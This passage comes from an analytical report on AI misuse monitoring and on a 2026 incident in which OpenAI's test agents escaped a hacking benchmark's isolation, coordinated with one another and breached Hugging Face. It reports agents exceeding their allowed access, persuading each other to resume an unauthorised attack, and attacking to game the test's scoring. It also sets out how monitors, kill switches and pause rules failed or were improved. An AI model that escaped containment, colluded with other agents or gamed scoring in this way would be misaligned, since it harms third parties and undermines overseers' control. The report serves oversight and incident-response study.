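Such people may well be extremely rare, since few people want to cause an epidemic and fewer still would try to do it themselves. But a lack of published cases is good evidence of rarity only if monitoring would have caught such people. If five people tried this in a year, a company that detects half of such attempts would miss all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while one that detects a tenth would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Developers don't publish a detection rate for real attackers, and they could hardly measure one.

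There is good reason to think monitoring misses some misuse. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some business customers' conversations, and the chikungunya researchers reached Claude through services covered by such agreements. A system designed to find accounts like Van Rootselaar's second one failed to detect it.

Safeguards may also be working. They blocked the chikungunya application and limited the bird flu researcher to models that could give him little help. A would-be attacker who is refused may give up, so the company has only a blocked question to report. He may also take the question to another company, in which case the first company's lack of serious incidents is very weak evidence about the overall danger.

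Finally, developers may know of cases they haven't published, possibly for legitimate reasons such as a police investigation or a fear of showing others what works. Anthropic also selects its most notable and novel cases for publication, and it regards open malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated. An amateur who announced that he wanted to poison a city might therefore be banned and visited by the police without appearing in a threat report.

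These monitoring results are modest evidence that people do not often openly try to make biological weapons with the most closely monitored models. They provide very weak evidence about careful attackers and almost no evidence about people using open models.

### Which team handles a case

Misuse cases seem to stay mostly with specialist enforcement teams. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence investigators work within its Safeguards organisation. The OpenAI staff who debated police referrals in 2025 came from investigations, operations, product policy and legal. Published accounts of these cases describe investigations, bans and referrals, but not the use of an AI safety incident plan. OpenAI's plan is broad enough to cover some of them, so the company may have used it without saying so.

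Threat reports have no deadlines. Anthropic's September 2026 report included cases dating back to the previous December. The company tells the authorities about a case when it considers this appropriate. California law probably would not have required it to report the biological cases, because the state's duty to report misuse depends on harm and Anthropic describes none. The Tumbler Ridge case would not have qualified either, since it involved eight deaths and no weapon of the kind the law lists.

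Specialist teams should still handle most cases, because they know how attackers behave and a formal incident process would struggle with 832 cyber bans in a year. But companies should escalate some cases to the incident plan, such as when a dangerous user returns after a ban or gets serious help with a pathogen. The company would then have to work out why its safeguards failed.

Better statistics would also help. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many requests it receives from law enforcement, but the second figure doesn't show how often Anthropic itself contacts the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If the report separates biological threats from threats of shootings, outsiders may learn whether OpenAI has found anyone like the man with the grudge.

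## Incidents caused by developers' own models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, although some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May. OpenAI has since paused training twice, disconnected its frontier training runs from the live internet and built a system that can stop research jobs within seconds. Its published action plan includes no new safeguard against biological misuse.

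### The Hugging Face breach

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on several models. An internal research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, caused some of it.

To find the limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI ran them with "reduced cyber refusals", as it put it in its first public account (OpenAI, 2026). It also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on these tests either, so OpenAI relied heavily on isolation. The isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in software the test environment depended on.

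The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for each other in a shared service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and got in using login credentials exposed online and further unknown flaws.

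| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet against the rules | An internal team sees some of this, but the significance does not reach the leaders who handle incidents in July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning of the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
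| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and responders find that it has been compromised | OpenAI rebuilds the service, reports the flaw to its maker and restarts the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the breach |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
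| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It tells Hugging Face, blocks the test and cuts network access for research jobs |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23–29 July | | It shuts down the research model and its relatives, including one version it finds only on the 29th |

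### Why OpenAI found out late

In its first account, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did discover it, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The discovery was also partly luck, because the agents set off the alert with an unrelated attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what the agents had done.

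Responders probably had their best chance to prevent the breach on 27 June. They already knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the shared service to move around the network, but they let the run continue. They might well have reacted differently to an outside hacker. Hacking looks normal in a test of hacking skill, so staff can easily miss when a model leaves the exercise.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner, and says this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is therefore adding a protocol for misaligned models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will set severity levels, name the teams that must respond, and specify who can stop a job, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI's public outline of the plan gives none of these details for misuse by customers.

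Staff are also now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the presumption of 27 June and resembles the "cannot rule out" rule that developers apply to dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity to see whether its expanded monitoring would have helped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than live monitoring because OpenAI already knew what to look for. An incident on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began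 reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### What outsiders learned

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said it would share more details once its investigation was complete, but it faced pressure to share more, and sooner. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the company's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions two days later. The day after that, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

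The full report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. It lists events to the minute and is far more detailed than anything the companies have published about misuse by customers.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own investigation the same day. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar explanation: most of the agents already had the right answers, but they attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the scoring to check how they had found them.

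The outside investigation concerned the models' behaviour. OpenAI is reviewing its staff's decisions itself, including the decision to let the June run continue, with oversight from a committee of its board. A court may eventually examine those decisions too. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number alone is little indication of how severe the incidents were. In July OpenAI said it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale, which could be true even if there were 79 smaller incidents.

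### Incidents elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Anthropic's incidents therefore began with a set-up mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through the isolation. Better isolation software would not necessarily prevent a set-up mistake, but monitoring for attacks on real systems might catch both kinds of incident.

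Anthropic's disclosure came more than a week after OpenAI's. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face breach, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

In each case the victim depends on the developer to work out what happened and tell them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the intrusion, but that was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and a week later OpenAI was still notifying service owners about newly found activity. The state laws described earlier would not necessarily speed up these notifications, since they require developers to report to public authorities, not to the organisation attacked. No one was hurt, so California's clause on loss of control would not apply, though its clause on deceptive models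 might.

### An accident with a misuse safeguard missing

The Hugging Face breach was an accident in the sense used here, because nobody intended the harm. For Hugging Face it was still an attack, and its staff had to replace stolen credentials whoever was behind it. Whether it was a crime is less clear. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is an offence only if a person does it "knowingly". An intrusion that could be a serious crime if a customer ordered it may therefore not be a crime if it happened during a test.

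OpenAI built its classifiers that detect hacking to stop malicious customers. It had switched them off for the test, so they were not running when the accident began.

OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so leaving them on would have interfered with the test. Other safeguards could have stayed on to limit attacks on other systems while still letting the models attempt the task. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would also have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

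The agents also influenced one another much as a malicious user influences a model. One agent had stopped because the attack on Hugging Face looked unauthorised, but it resumed after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign had similarly got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which might also make them harder for people to fool.

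The same problem could arise in biology, where OpenAI also tests models that almost never refuse. An escape is hard to imagine if the test consists of written questions, but the isolation and monitoring around the test matter much more if the model can order materials or run laboratory equipment, as in the case of the laboratory that asked for a better yield.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times in 2026, and some of the pauses overlapped:

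- It paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, as it reported in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) the day before it disclosed the breach.
- After the breach, it paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It reviewed jobs individually before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).
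- On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.
- It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
- After the incident of 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

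The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November. These decisions limit misuse as well as accidents.

The pauses are fairly good evidence that a developer will use its control even when doing so sets it back. OpenAI says the work significantly delayed its research. The September halt is the strongest example, because the company stopped its best models after a breach far smaller than July's. But the company chose every pause itself, and the longest ones followed public embarrassment. On 27 June, when it had less evidence and there was no publicity, it did not pause.

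### What the new rules cover

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal, the company said the breach was not the only reason for the wider tightening of its standards. No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's list of safety posts, *Safety*, includes an updated Model Spec and a post on detecting misalignment from October, but no new framework. The 2025 version therefore still appears to determine which kinds of misuse OpenAI tracks. The changes the company described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security during development, and don't indicate whether the thresholds for misuse will change.

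OpenAI's September guidelines on training are narrower. They recommend checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and automatically pausing a run when a serious alert goes off. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They therefore do not apply to a model once staff or customers are using it.

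The post of 18 November covers a model's life in three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes without live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During internal deployment, staff can connect a model to the internet, their messaging system and the company's code. This raises the risk, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and close monitoring. The third stage is external deployment, and only its heading mentions misuse.

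That division is consistent with the Preparedness Framework and leaves the same gap in coverage of malicious employees. IT之家 reports that the internal safeguards focus on models that bypass restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. These safeguards might catch an employee who used a model to steal data, but probably not one who asked it about his failing lab cultures.

OpenAI can now stop research jobs through a system called Control Room. Every job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised before producing more output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that jobs in which models act as agents must also have an approved safety case. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the models also stop if the system fails.

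The switch takes 35 seconds, counted from the decision to intervene. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because staff decided not to stop the run. On 19 July, it would have saved time only after someone had understood the alert. The new monitors and the 30-minute rule therefore probably matter more than the switch.

### Stopping a model and stopping a person

| | The developer's own model | An outside misuser |
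|---|---|---|
| Main ways to intervene | Halt training, stop jobs, cut network access, withhold a release | Block requests, ban accounts, tell the police or other companies |
| Speed | Up to 35 seconds after a decision, for OpenAI's research jobs | A classifier can block a request at once; an investigation can take days |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the developer, through delays and computing costs | Also harmless users who are blocked or reported by mistake |
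| What it leaves behind | Stolen data, and any access the model gained to other systems | The person's knowledge, files and intentions |
| How it can fail | Staff misread an alert, or the model evades monitoring | The person opens another account or uses another model |

OpenAI can stop a training run on suspicion because doing so requires no proof of bad intent, raises no customer privacy concerns, and can't lead a customer to move a project to a competitor. A 30-minute rule for customers would make sense only for mild measures, such as temporarily limiting an account that seemed to be getting serious help with a pathogen.

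Even so, stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI's agents had copied private data and code from Hugging Face by the time OpenAI intervened. Similarly, the group in Yemen still had its simulation software after Anthropic banned the group's accounts.

### Did biological safeguards change?

OpenAI's plan after the breach covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It does not change the company's biological classifiers, rules on access to biological information or thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic tightened its limits on advanced biology in June, before either company disclosed its incidents, so that change was not a response to the incidents.

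Some of the new measures should help indirectly against biological misuse. OpenAI is restricting access to model weights, which would make it harder to steal a model and use it to grow a pathogen. Stronger isolation would also make biological tests safer. But OpenAI applies its strictest controls to Astra and to work on cyberattacks. Its new monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards, none of which occur in an ordinary conversation about growing a virus.

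Developers tend to repair whatever has just gone wrong. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and after the Hugging Face breach it rebuilt its research systems. Nothing in the breach suggested that existing biological classifiers had failed, so it would be unfair to expect new ones in response. No comparable biological incident has become public, so the pressure to improve those safeguards has to come from tests and forecasts.
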